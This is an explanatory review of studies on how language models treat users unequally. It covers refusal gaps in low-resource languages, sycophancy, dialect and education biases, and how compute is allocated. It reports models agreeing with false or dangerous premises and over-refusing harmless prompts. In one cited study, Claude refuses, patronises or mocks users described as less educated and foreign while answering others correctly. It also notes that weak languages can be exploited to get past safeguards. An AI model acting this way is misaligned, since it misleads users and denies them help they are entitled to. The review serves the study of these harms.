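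They then built a small classifier that uses the same internal signals and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language. The system strengthened the harmful direction when the classifier judged a prompt harmful and removed that direction when it judged the prompt harmless. Refusals of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.8% to 12.7%, so most of the gain in safety came from better calibration. Replies took 0.7% to 2.2% longer.

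The paper's title overstates its results. Even after the repair, refusal rates stayed well below the 87.9% in high-resource languages. Most of Gemma's remaining failures were harmful prompts that the new classifier labeled harmless. Qwen mostly failed to refuse even after the system strengthened the direction. In Amharic, the unrepaired Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its refusals did not track harm. The study also covered only small models, and larger ones may work differently.

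### Agreeing with false or dangerous premises

Refusal tests miss conversations in which the model goes along with a user's false belief, a tendency researchers call *sycophancy*. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured it in six open-weight models and 38 languages, on 33 topics ranging from entertainment to illegal activities and drug use.

Small models often write poorly in rare languages, so Shah and colleagues did not ask them to write anything. For each prompt they prepared one reply that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused. They then calculated how probable the model found each reply, using the average

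*S = (1/N) × Σ log P(tᵢ)*,

where *N* is the number of tokens in the reply and *P(tᵢ)* is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the prompt and the tokens before it. Dividing by *N* keeps a long reply from losing merely because it is long. If the agreeing reply had the higher average, the prompt counted as a case of sycophancy. With 150 prompts per topic and language, each model faced 188,100 such choices.

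The table gives the share of prompts on which each model preferred to agree. The last group contains five languages, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, that are almost absent from the data developers use to teach models to follow instructions.

| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Almost no training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
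| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

The gap between the first and last groups ranged from 11.1 percentage points for Llama to 36.4 for Sarvam-M. It was about as large on dangerous topics as on harmless ones. For Qwen, it was 19.8 points on the most safety-critical topics and 18.2 on neutral ones. A Khmer speaker with a mistaken belief about a dangerous subject, such as drugs, therefore got no extra protection.

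Some of this may be confusion rather than agreement. A model that could not read Khmer might choose between the two replies at random and score about 50%, which is close to several figures in the last column. Chance is less likely to explain the rates above 70% that several models reached on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao, though a model could also favour one reply's wording for unrelated reasons. Because the models only chose between replies, the test does not show what they would have written.

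Sarvam-M, from the Indian company whose tokeniser handled Odia efficiently, did as well in the low-resource group, which includes Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, as in the high-resource one. Gemma 3's results were nearly equal across the two groups. Shah and colleagues attribute this partly to tokenisers that break these languages into fewer pieces, and describe the evidence as causal. But the developers of these models also trained them on more text in these languages, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the tokeniser from that of the training data. It does show that a small model can protect speakers of some low-resource languages about as well as speakers of major ones.

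### Failed answers that look like refusals

In the government exercise, one prompt was a question in Telugu about whether a named man in Yokohama was someone's biological parent. The model replied with an almost incomprehensible passage about a film star. A grader who looks only for harm would find none, but this was because the model failed to answer, not because it deliberately protected anyone's privacy.

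*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, October 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers gave ten models 296 harmful requests in seven languages. Each request asked the model to use a particular web page, and the researchers recorded whether the model opened the page and whether its answer was harmful. A language model then sorted a sample of the answers recorded as not harmful into refusals, replies that blamed difficulty with the language, unusable answers and answers that were in fact harmful.

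In one version of the test, the models had to answer in the language of the page. Among 200 non-harmful answers in Chinese and Hindi from four small models, only 40.0% were real refusals, while 51.5% were failures, meaning they were unusable or blamed the language. In Igbo and Swahili, 17.9% were refusals and 79.2% were failures. Some vague answers may have been deliberate attempts to avoid helping. If those are not counted as failures, the failure rate falls to 34.5% for Chinese and Hindi and 62.5% for Igbo and Swahili. A language model sorted the answers and no human checked its work, so all these figures are approximate.

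The six larger or commercial models did much better. Real refusals made up 70.4% to 90.9% of their non-harmful answers in every language tested this way.

When the request itself was in one of the four low-resource languages, the small models' share of harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7%, but their estimated share of unusable answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. Refusals stayed near 25%. Counting harmful answers alone would therefore make the small models look safer in these languages. In a separate check, they could state the purpose of 99.2% of the English requests but only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in the low-resource languages. Someone asking an innocent question in Igbo would probably get many useless answers too.

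A model's poor understanding of a language can limit the harm it does, but that protection ends once the model improves. The four commercial models understood the low-resource languages much better, and their share of harmful answers rose from 46.5% in English to 60.7% in those languages. They were also less selective about opening pages in Igbo. They opened the page for 73.3% of harmful requests in Igbo, compared with 39.1% in English, while the rate for harmless requests was about 95% in both languages. These tests used pages chosen because they directly supported the harmful purpose, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

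Other studies of African languages have found similar failures. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes unstable answers in Twi and Hausa, and Amharic answers that repeated the question or were in corrupted script. Zhang and colleagues found few cases of incomprehension when they checked Grok, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the model. A fair comparison of languages has to count refusals, harmful answers and failed answers separately.

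Researchers have also shown that people can exploit weak languages deliberately, so these gaps endanger people who never use the languages themselves.

### Harmless messages that safeguards block

Speakers of low-resource languages do not always face more over-refusal, and English speakers sometimes face more. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. More than 60% of these refusals concerned race or ethnicity, so training against racist content in English may have led the model to refuse prompts because of the words in them. Gemini refused none in either language. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on rewriting hateful text to remove the hate. The models refused this harmless task substantially more often in Spanish than in the other languages.

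*TukaBench* (2026) compared English with six African languages. Models often refused close to half of its harmless prompts, with no clear difference between English and the African languages, but they gave more off-target answers in the African languages. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 refused none of its harmless test prompts without added instructions and 0.34% in the Claude app, for seven languages combined. Some of this gap comes from the choice of prompts, since a test can include more or fewer harmless requests that sound alarming.

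Speakers of low-resource languages can also encounter both errors in the same model, which fails to refuse many harmful prompts and refuses many harmless ones. In Aziz and colleagues' tests, Qwen refused harmless prompts in Yoruba almost as often as harmful ones (39.8% versus 43.5%).

In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested whether five open systems for flagging harmful messages wrongly flagged harmless ones or missed hateful ones. They used hate-speech test sets in 11 languages that native speakers had written or checked. Some messages were harmless but resembled hate speech, for example because they quoted an insult to object to it. Others were hateful but contained no slurs or swear words.

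A simple list of offensive words flagged 52.7% of the harmless English messages and missed 60.7% of the hateful ones. In Arabic, it flagged only 4.3% of the harmless messages but missed all the hateful ones, because it barely covered Arabic. The rate of wrongly flagged messages alone would make the list seem far better for Arabic speakers than for English speakers.

PolyGuard, a safety moderation model trained for 17 languages, flagged 69.0% of the harmless Arabic messages, its highest rate in any language. It also missed 15.9% of the hateful Arabic messages, compared with 0.7% to 5.7% in nine other languages. Its miss rate was higher only for Hindi written in Latin letters, at 40.0%. Native speakers could usually tell the hateful Arabic messages from the harmless ones.

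The high rate of wrongly flagged Arabic messages may be partly chance. When a test compares many languages, one will come last even if the system treats them all alike. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that with ten languages, 100 messages in each and a true error rate of 10% in every language, the best and worst languages would still differ by 9.2 percentage points on average. The share of messages PolyGuard wrongly flagged differed by 12.3 points between its best and worst languages, close to the 12.6 or so that chance alone would produce. The differences in missed hate speech were much larger than chance would produce.

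All three researchers work for or advise Tuteliq, a company that sells systems for detecting harmful behaviour, and they disclose that they stand to gain if others adopt their approach. They did not test the company's products, and they published their code and data. The systems for checking chatbot requests were also tested on a task they weren't designed for, so their error rates in normal use could be quite different.

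### How much computing effort explains

In most of these tests, gaps appeared even though the researchers ran each model with the same settings in every language and gave no language a weaker model or a shorter review. Training is the most likely cause of many of these gaps. Sarvam-M and Gemma 3 did about as well in the low-resource languages their developers had prepared them for as in major ones, and Aziz and colleagues restored many refusals with a few dozen examples and almost no extra computing.

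More computing may even widen the gap. Sabadin and colleagues compared a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, a model that checks messages for harm, with an 8-billion-parameter version that uses far more computing per message. The larger version caught more hateful messages in nine languages, including English, where the share missed fell from 15.0% to 8.6%. It caught fewer in the two languages where the smaller version already missed the largest shares. The share missed rose from 49.7% to 63.4% in Arabic and from 72.1% to 77.1% in Hindi written in Latin letters. The larger version was much better at ranking hateful messages above harmless ones in the other nine languages, slightly better in Arabic and no better in this form of Hindi.

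No published study appears to measure safety compute by language, and OpenAI's two disclosed figures don't separate it by language. The closest evidence concerns ordinary reasoning. *mmPISA-bench* (2026) gave models questions from a school test in 43 languages, with reasoning effort fixed at one setting. For Claude, Thai needed 2.71 times as many input tokens and 2.01 times as many output tokens as English. Languages that used more tokens tended to have lower accuracy. If the same holds for safety checks, a provider could use more compute to check Thai than English and still protect Thai speakers less well.

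If training leaves a screening model weaker in some languages, a cascade could also give harmful requests in those languages less safety compute. With the larger Qwen3Guard as the first screen, about 91% of this kind of hate speech in English would go on to the slower reviewer, but only about 23% in Hindi written in Latin letters.

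## Worse answers by dialect, education and origin

Two people can write to the same model in English and still get answers of different quality. They may write in different varieties of the language, such as standard English, African American English or the English of a learner. One of them may also have told the service about their schooling or home country. Researchers look for such differences with a *disparity audit*, which gives a system matched requests from different groups and compares the replies. Most of these audits send every version of a question to the same model, so a router can't explain the gaps they find. (A router that reacts to dialect, the subject of an audit by Koul, could widen them.)

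### Users described as less educated or foreign

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested how a model's answers change when it has a description of the user. They placed a short first-person biography before each question and varied the person's education, command of English and country of origin. For comparison, they also asked each question without a biography.

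The researchers used the 817 multiple-choice questions in TruthfulQA, many of which invite a common misconception, and 1,000 multiple-choice science exam questions from SciQ. They ran everything four times on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B.

GPT-4 wrote some of the biographies, following instructions to portray someone "very educated" or "very uneducated", in some cases with poor English. In these tests, all three models did significantly worse on TruthfulQA for less educated users and for non-native speakers, and the drop was largest for users who were both.

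These biographies differed in many details besides schooling, so the researchers also wrote pairs for one American and one Iranian, with the same hobbies and very similar wording, so that only education differed within each pair. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Model and test | No biography | American, more educated | Iranian, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, less educated |
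|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |

Claude's science results show how traits can compound. Compared with its score for the more educated American, Claude scored 2.4 percentage points lower for the less educated American and no lower for the more educated Iranian, but 24.8 points lower for the less educated Iranian. An audit that varied one trait at a time would have missed nearly all of that drop.

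The other two models fit the paper's title less well. GPT-4 barely changed in this version of the test. Llama scored lower on science with every biography, and lower for the more educated American than for the less educated one. It scored higher on TruthfulQA with a biography than without one. The extra text seems to have affected Llama as much as the person described did. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar effect in other models, where adding an irrelevant user profile was enough to lower accuracy by up to 4.3%. Comparing one biography with another is therefore fairer than comparing a biography with none.

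Foreign users did not always get worse answers. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also adapted real doctoral students' web biographies, changing the names and countries. With these, Claude scored 82.2% on TruthfulQA for a Chinese man and 72.3% for an Iranian woman. Its scores were also lower for women than for men on average. GPT-4's and Llama's scores barely varied by country among these highly educated users. For less educated users, Claude's science score was about 92% for Americans, 84% for Chinese users and 80% for Iranians. GPT-4's fell by two or three points for all three countries.

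### Refusals and condescending replies

Some of Claude's lost accuracy came from questions it declined to answer. It refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography and 3.0% for less educated Americans. GPT-4 refused almost no questions from any group, and Llama never refused more than 2%.

The researchers read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, compared with less than 1% for more educated users and for the other two models. One reply began "Well shucks, them's some mighty big scientific words". Others were polite but assumed the user could not cope with the answer. In the 2024 version of the paper, Poole-Dayan and colleagues quote Claude telling a user that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".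 Claude declined to answer less educated users from Iran or Russia on subjects including nuclear power, drugs, anatomy and women's health.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest two causes. The training data may reflect many native speakers' prejudice against non-native speakers. Developers also train models on people's ratings of answers, and raters who know little about a subject may prefer answers that confirm their beliefs. A model could learn from this to give less accurate answers to people who seem uninformed.

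A third explanation is that Claude sometimes treated the biography as a character to play. The prompt didn't explain what the biography was for, and one reply included the stage direction "speaks in simple, broken English". A model imitating an uneducated person might also get science questions wrong on purpose. The user would still get wrong answers, but the developer would have a different problem to fix.

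### Newer models

All three models date from 2024, though the paper appeared at a conference in 2026. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on models released in 2026, so the paper's figures don't describe the services people use now.

Outright refusal has probably become rarer. *HealMed* (2026) asked four commercial models open-ended medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the questions, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. But this test compared languages, and its questions did not describe the user. Even a model that rarely refuses could give some people worse answers.

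*Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026) compared how GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B responded to different users asking for career advice. The researchers wrote 30 prompts, each in eight versions that described the user as younger or older, male or female, and US-born or immigrant. Both models answered every time. The researchers then counted words that express doubt, such as "might" and "perhaps", and measured how positive each reply sounded.

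GPT-4 used about 0.33 more hedging words per 100 with younger men than with older US-born women. The replies were about 150 words long, so the difference was roughly one extra hedging word, such as "might", in every two replies. Llama's replies sounded less positive to older immigrant women than to younger immigrant men.

These differences may well be due to chance. The researchers made 224 comparisons, covering 28 pairs of identities on four measures in two models. If identity had no effect, about 11 comparisons would still be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers did not correct for this, and they describe the results as exploratory. They also used the same January 2024 version of GPT-4 as Poole-Dayan and colleagues, so the study adds no evidence about newer models. Slightly more cautious career advice also isn't necessarily worse.

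### Questions in other Englishes

People rarely say who they are when they ask a question, but everyone writes in some dialect. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) converted the questions from three multiple-choice tests into six varieties of English. They used Multi-VALUE, a program that applies grammar rules documented by linguists. It can turn "She is always studying" into the African American English "She always be studying". They left the answer options in standard English.

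GPT-4o-mini was the strongest of the three models tested. The table shows how many percentage points its accuracy fell in the three dialects that changed nearly every question. BoolQ contains questions people typed into Google, and MMLU covers 57 subjects from accounting to religion.

| Dialect | BoolQ | SciQ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | 1.9 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Indian English | 2.3 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
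| Singaporean English | 3.1 | 1.6 | 2.8 |

The paper's abstract gives a much larger figure, a reduction of up to 20%, but that figure counts only the questions a model had answered correctly in standard English. Any rewording will make a model miss some questions it had answered correctly and answer correctly some it had missed, and this measure ignores the gains. On MMLU in Singaporean English, the small model Gemma-2B missed 21.6% of the questions it had answered correctly in standard English, yet its overall accuracy was 34.1% in both versions. For GPT-4o-mini on the same test, the figures imply a loss of about 8.0 points and a gain of about 5.2. The net loss of 2.8 points better reflects how much worse off a Singaporean user would be.

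Pan and colleagues found that three grammatical structures caused much of the drop in performance: "y'all", the use of "it" where standard English has "there", and leaving out "is" or "are" before a noun. Each accounted for at least 45% of the drop on the questions where it applied. Developers might therefore close much of the gap by training models on a few structures that several dialects share.

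Dialect text generated by rules may understate the problem. According to Pan and colleagues, human-written African American English caused larger performance losses than text from Multi-VALUE. ReDial contains more than 1,200 reasoning questions, including programming and school mathematics, in paired standard and African American English. According to *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026), ReDial's results show that models are broadly unreliable on the African American English versions. Models also did consistently worse on Indian English than on American English in M-MD3, a test that used real conversations and asked the model to work out a target word.

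Similar failures occur in commercial products. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, with questions in standard English and five other dialects. On the page for a jacket, Rufus answered "is this jacket machine washable?" with care instructions, but answered "this here jacket machine washable?" with links to other jackets. Rufus gave worse answers in the less favoured dialects, and typing errors widened the gap. Because the audit covered the whole product, the fault could lie in the model or in the search system that supplies it with information.

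### Less fluent English

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tried to find out which differences between learners' and native speakers' English affect chatbots' answers. They took real requests that people had written to chatbots in Chinese and had a model translate each one into English at skill levels from one to four on each of five dimensions: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling and punctuation. They then gave 5,000 of these requests to 34 open-weight models, and another model scored the replies out of five.

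The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their replies, but their replies to less fluent requests were still worse overall. When a request scored one level higher on a dimension, reply quality was 0.04 to 0.14 points higher, and the differences were largest for content and mechanics.

These numbers look small, but so does the gain from using a larger model. Zhou and colleagues found that a model ten times as large scored only about 0.21 points higher. If the effect of each dimension is steady across its scale, going from the lowest level to the highest on the strongest one would add about 0.42 points, as much as two tenfold increases in model size. A learner using a large model could therefore get replies no better than a fluent writer gets from a much smaller one.

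The evidence has weak points. Models wrote the translations and scored the replies, and the scores correlated only moderately with human judgement (0.55). The content dimension covers how well a request develops its ideas, so some of the weaker requests may have given the model less information. When Zhou and colleagues compared requests with closely matched meanings, better content, vocabulary and mechanics still helped, organisation made almost no difference, and better grammar went with slightly worse replies. They looked only at the first reply, and a learner could often get a better one by asking again, though this would take extra time and effort.

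### What matched prompts can show

Modern dialect audits draw heavily on *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024) by Hofmann and colleagues. They showed older models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, pairs of tweets in African American and standard English and asked about the people who wrote them. The models linked the African American English versions with negative adjectives, less prestigious jobs and criminality. When a prompt named the writer's race, the models expressed more positive stereotypes. Training had apparently made them careful about the word "Black" but not about the dialect.

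This result was about what models said about a speaker, and doesn't show that the speaker would get worse answers. Harvey and colleagues also found that the paired tweets differed in more than dialect. The people who rewrote the tweets in standard English had made them more formal, and more than 10% of the originals contained more swear words than their rewrites. Some of the negative judgements may have been due to the swearing.

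Each way of signalling identity tests something different. A stated identity shows how a model reacts to a label, while dialect generated by rules shows how it handles particular grammar. Authentic text is closest to real use, but it also differs in topic, tone and formality. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that labels and dialect could have opposite effects. One model declined more often when a user said he was Black than when he said he was White, but less often when the instruction was in dialect. Haq and Saldías attribute this to safety filters, but only 38 of the 1,743 failures they counted were outright refusals. Most of the others were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found more prejudice when a prompt named the speaker's dialect than when the text was written in it,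 whereas Hofmann and colleagues had found the reverse for race.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison of such signals in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They sent 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2 and two small open models, asking whether to see a doctor, what salary to request and whether an employer was breaking the law. They signalled the user's race or gender through a first name, earlier conversations or an explicit label, and also signalled race through dialect. The right answer never depended on race or gender.

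The type of signal affected the answers more than the user's group did. Patterns of answers were very similar for Black and White users with the same type of signal (a correlation of about 0.98), but less similar for the same group with different signals (about 0.66). In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, Black users appeared to do better with at least one signal and worse with another. An audit using only one signal would have differed from the result for most signals on the direction of the racial gap 32% of the time.

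A model can treat users differently without identifying their group. When asked to guess, GPT-5.2 identified users as Black 99.3% of the time when they had an explicit label, but only 9.7% of the time when they wrote in African American English. OLMo 2, one of the open models, never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, yet its answers changed more with dialect than those of the other two models.

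*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Vohra and Ravikiran of hiring, lending and medical triage, in which applications differed only by name. None of its 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. This offers some reassurance about bias based on names, but an audit that varies only names can rule out little about dialect.

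Matched prompts differ only in the user's biography, so if the answers get worse, the biography is the cause. They don't show how often this happens to real users. If a description lowers accuracy by *d* points and accompanies a share *s* of a group's requests, the group's average loss is *s × d*. With Claude's 24.8 points and a hypothetical share of 1%, the average loss would be only about a quarter of a point. But someone whose profile is stored in a chatbot's memory could lose the full 24.8 points on every question.

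People probably write to AI in learner English much more often than they give it an unflattering biography of themselves. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) found that people in Asia, Oceania and Africa used English with AI more than estimates of English competence in their populations suggest. Some of these early users may know English better than their neighbours, but others are presumably writing in a language they know less well.

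### Knowing less and giving less

A user can get a worse answer because the model can't do better or because it does less than it could. Claude's results on the science test are a clear case of the second. Claude answered 95.6% of the questions correctly when it had no information about the user, so it could have given the less educated Iranian user better answers to the same questions.

One possible reason for worse answers to questions in dialect is that the model misreads them. Haq and Saldías cite research that found African American English in as little as 0.007% of the documents in one major training collection, partly because automatic filters had removed it. If a model understands the dialect, asking it to translate the question into standard English first should help. Pan and colleagues report that large gaps remained when other researchers tried this, which suggests the models misread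 some of the questions.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open-weight models on real tweets and found that all of them favoured standard English even when the user wrote in African American English. This preference could spoil a message that the user wanted in their own dialect, though it doesn't make an answer wrong.

Giving less seems the worse wrong, mainly because the better answer was already available. To help Odia speakers, a company may have to build a new tokeniser or make other users wait. Giving the Iranian user the answer Claude gave everyone else would take nothing from anyone, although retraining the model to do so would take resources. Giving less is also more insulting, because the model treats a fact about the person as a reason to withhold what they asked for. The user is also unlikely to find out, because they never see other users' answers.

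A model can reasonably use simpler words or add an example for some users, as a good teacher would, but this doesn't justify choosing a wrong option in a multiple-choice test or refusing a question about anatomy because the user grew up in a village. Claude explained some refusals by saying it did not want to "guess and possibly mislead you", but it answered the same question correctly when the user seemed educated.

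Whether a model misread the question or gave a worse answer than it could have matters less to the person harmed, since a wrong answer about a medicine is equally dangerous either way. Developers are also sometimes to blame for what a model fails to understand, because they decide which texts to filter out and which dialects to test. A company that knows its model misreads African American English and could fix this with a few thousand training examples has little more excuse than one whose model gives villagers condescending answers.

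## Spending compute where it helps most

Most of the gaps described so far appeared when every user got the same model with the same settings. A provider can also treat requests unequally on purpose, by giving more compute to those that gain most from it. The argument for doing so assumes that compute is scarce, that an extra unit improves some answers much more than others, and that the provider should aim for the greatest total benefit to its users. If all three assumptions are true, equal shares are wasteful, because moving compute from a request that gains little to one that gains a lot increases the total benefit.

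Compute is scarce, as providers' spending on it shows, but the degree of scarcity varies. When demand is low, some chips sit idle, so extra reasoning for one user takes little from anyone else.

There is also good evidence that extra compute helps some requests more than others. The *marginal benefit* of compute is the improvement from one more unit on a given request. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured it by having models answer 200 competition maths questions many times and taking the majority answer from groups of one to 16 attempts. Models answered some questions correctly on the first attempt, so more attempts added nothing. On others, accuracy rose steeply with more attempts, and some answers stayed wrong regardless of the number of attempts.

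With two attempts at every question, the small model Qwen2.5-7B got 49.1% right. Giving more attempts to the questions predicted to benefit most raised this to 54.1%, with slightly fewer attempts in total. The paper's headline figure is a relative improvement of 12.8%, but in that comparison the adaptive method used 2.58 attempts per question on average, while the equal split used two.

### Predicting which answers will improve

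A provider has to estimate how much extra compute will improve an answer before allocating it. Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) offered an early way to do this in *Learning How Hard to Think*, using models that are now well out of date. They had a model attempt each training question many times (128 times in maths) and recorded how often it succeeded. They then trained a lightweight predictor to estimate how much each further attempt would help, given only the text of a new question. When a batch of questions arrives, the system assigns attempts one at a time, always to the question with the largest predicted gain.

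In maths and programming, where an answer is either right or wrong, the gain has a simple formula. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then after *b* attempts one more raises the chance of at least one success by

*p × (1 − p)^b*.

Suppose *p* is 0.5 for an easy question and 0.1 for a hard one. Successive attempts at the easy question add 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. Attempts at the hard one add 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, which start smaller but shrink more slowly. If the system has three attempts to share, the easy question gets all of them. If it has eight, the easy question still gets three and the hard one gets five. In tests by Damani and colleagues, most attempts likewise went to easy and medium questions at the smallest budgets and to hard ones at the largest.

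Damani and colleagues' method matched the quality of equal shares with up to 50% less compute, or improved quality by up to 10% with the same amount. The savings were 25% to 50% in maths, once the budget averaged at least eight attempts per question, but only 0% to 10% in ordinary chat, where they acknowledge that equal shares performed "almost at par". The case for unequal shares was weakest for the requests that most resemble everyday use. The maths results also assumed a checker that could pick out a correct answer whenever the model had produced one, which a live service rarely has.

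The method can give a question no attempts and reply "I don't know". This makes sense for the coding problems, half of which the model never solved. But the predictor doesn't always distinguish problems the model can't solve from those it rarely solves. If the predicted chance of success is 1% when the true chance is zero, the formula shows a small gain from every further attempt, and the method wastes compute on the problem. At larger compute budgets in coding, these errors made one version of the method perform worse than dividing compute equally among the problems.

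*Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (Zuo and Zhu, 2025) lets the system learn as it goes instead of using a separate predictor. It treats the task as a *bandit problem*, named after a gambler who must play slot machines to find out which ones pay. In the basic version, every unsolved question gets one more attempt per round, and a question drops out once a scoring model accepts one of its answers. With nine questions that have a 50% chance of success per attempt and one that has a 5% chance, this method takes 38 attempts on average, two for each of the nine and 20 for the last. If all ten questions got as many attempts as the hardest one needs, the total would be about 200.

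Under equal budgets, Zuo and Zhu report gains of up to 11.10 percentage points on a set of 500 maths problems, 10.82 on a harder mathematics competition and 11.23 on a programming test. These figures count a question as solved if any attempt was right, but a user normally sees only one answer. When Zuo and Zhu scored only the final answer, the maths gains they highlight were 1.4 to 3.4 points.

The basic version wastes compute on questions that the model can't solve, so Zuo and Zhu added a rule that favours questions with more varied answers. They tested it on problems that a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, had failed in its early attempts. In one set of 71, the model had not solved 49 after 500 attempts, and Zuo and Zhu call these unsolvable. About 19% of the answers to them were incomplete or badly formatted, compared with 12% for the other 22, and these broken answers made the responses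 less varied. The rule therefore shifted compute towards problems that the model could eventually solve, without anyone having to identify them.

"Unsolvable" here means unsolvable by one small model with one style of prompt. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) reports that, on a set of difficult science questions, adding similar questions to the prompt as examples raised the share solved within two attempts from 72.7% to 75.8%, and within eight from 85.9% to 87.9%. When a model keeps failing to solve a question, trying a different approach may be better than dropping the question.

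Cutting compute for questions that seem hopeless could also hurt some users more than others. In tests by Nawal and colleagues, small models gave many unusable answers in Igbo and Swahili. A rule that treats broken output as a sign of a hopeless question might cut compute for speakers of these languages first. Zuo and Zhu tested only maths and code, so nobody knows whether this would happen in practice.

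Adaptive methods also need a reliable way to check answers. *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?* (2026) reports strong gains on the four easier levels of a maths test and weaker gains on the hardest level, where the automatic checks were less reliable.

Some newer methods let the model decide how much compute to spend. With *CODA* (2026), models spend fewer tokens on easy questions and more on hard ones. Dividing one budget among several questions seems to be much harder for them. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models exams of five, 10 or 20 maths questions, with points for each question and a single limit on reasoning for the whole exam. The models mostly worked through the questions in order (a correlation of 0.68), and the points made almost no difference. In the 20-question exams, the five open-weight models that the researchers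 ran themselves did substantial work on only 40% of the questions on average. If a provider let such a model divide effort among users' requests, it would mainly favour the users whose requests came first.

### Two groups and one budget

A small model of two groups shows what maximising does to people whom a system already serves badly. Suppose that groups A and B are the same size and that answer quality runs from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). With *c* units of compute per person, quality is

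*0.9 × (1 − e^−c)* for group A and *0.6 × (1 − e^−c)* for group B.

Both curves rise steeply at first and then level off. B's answer quality never exceeds 0.6, however much compute it gets, perhaps because the developer had little training text in its language. For one person from each group, the table compares equal shares of compute with the division that gives the largest total quality, both when there are four units to divide and when there is only one.

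| Units to divide | Division | Compute for A | Compute for B | Quality for A | Quality for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Equal shares | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.778 | 0.519 |
| 4 | Largest total | 2.20 | 1.80 | 0.801 | 0.501 |
| 1 | Equal shares | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.354 | 0.236 |
| 1 | Largest total | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.454 | 0.154 |

To find the largest total, compare what one more sliver of compute would add in each group. If A has *a* units and B has *b*, the marginal benefits are *0.9 × e^−a* and *0.6 × e^−b*. As long as one is higher than the other, moving compute to the group with the higher figure increases the total. The total is at its largest when the two are equal:

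*0.9 × e^−a = 0.6 × e^−b*, so *a − b* = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405.

This is the *equal-marginal-benefit rule*. Zhai and colleagues express the same idea as a price, meaning the minimum improvement in quality that justifies another unit of compute. The system gives a request more compute only while the improvement meets this minimum, and it adjusts the minimum until the budget is used up. In the example, the minimum is about 0.10 of quality per unit when there are four units to divide and 0.45 when there is one.

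Under the rule, A gets 0.405 units more than B whenever the budget is large enough to serve both. This gap affects B more when the budget is small, because it takes up a larger share of the total. Compared with equal shares, maximising lowers B's quality by 3.5% when there are four units to divide and by 35% when there is only one. If there are fewer than 0.405 units, B gets nothing, because even the first small amount given to B would add less than giving the same amount to A.

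Maximising the total therefore does more harm to the group that the system already serves worse when compute is scarce. The total rises by only 0.3% with four units and 3.1% with one. If real services behave like this, the harm would be greatest where compute is most limited, such as on free plans or at busy hours.

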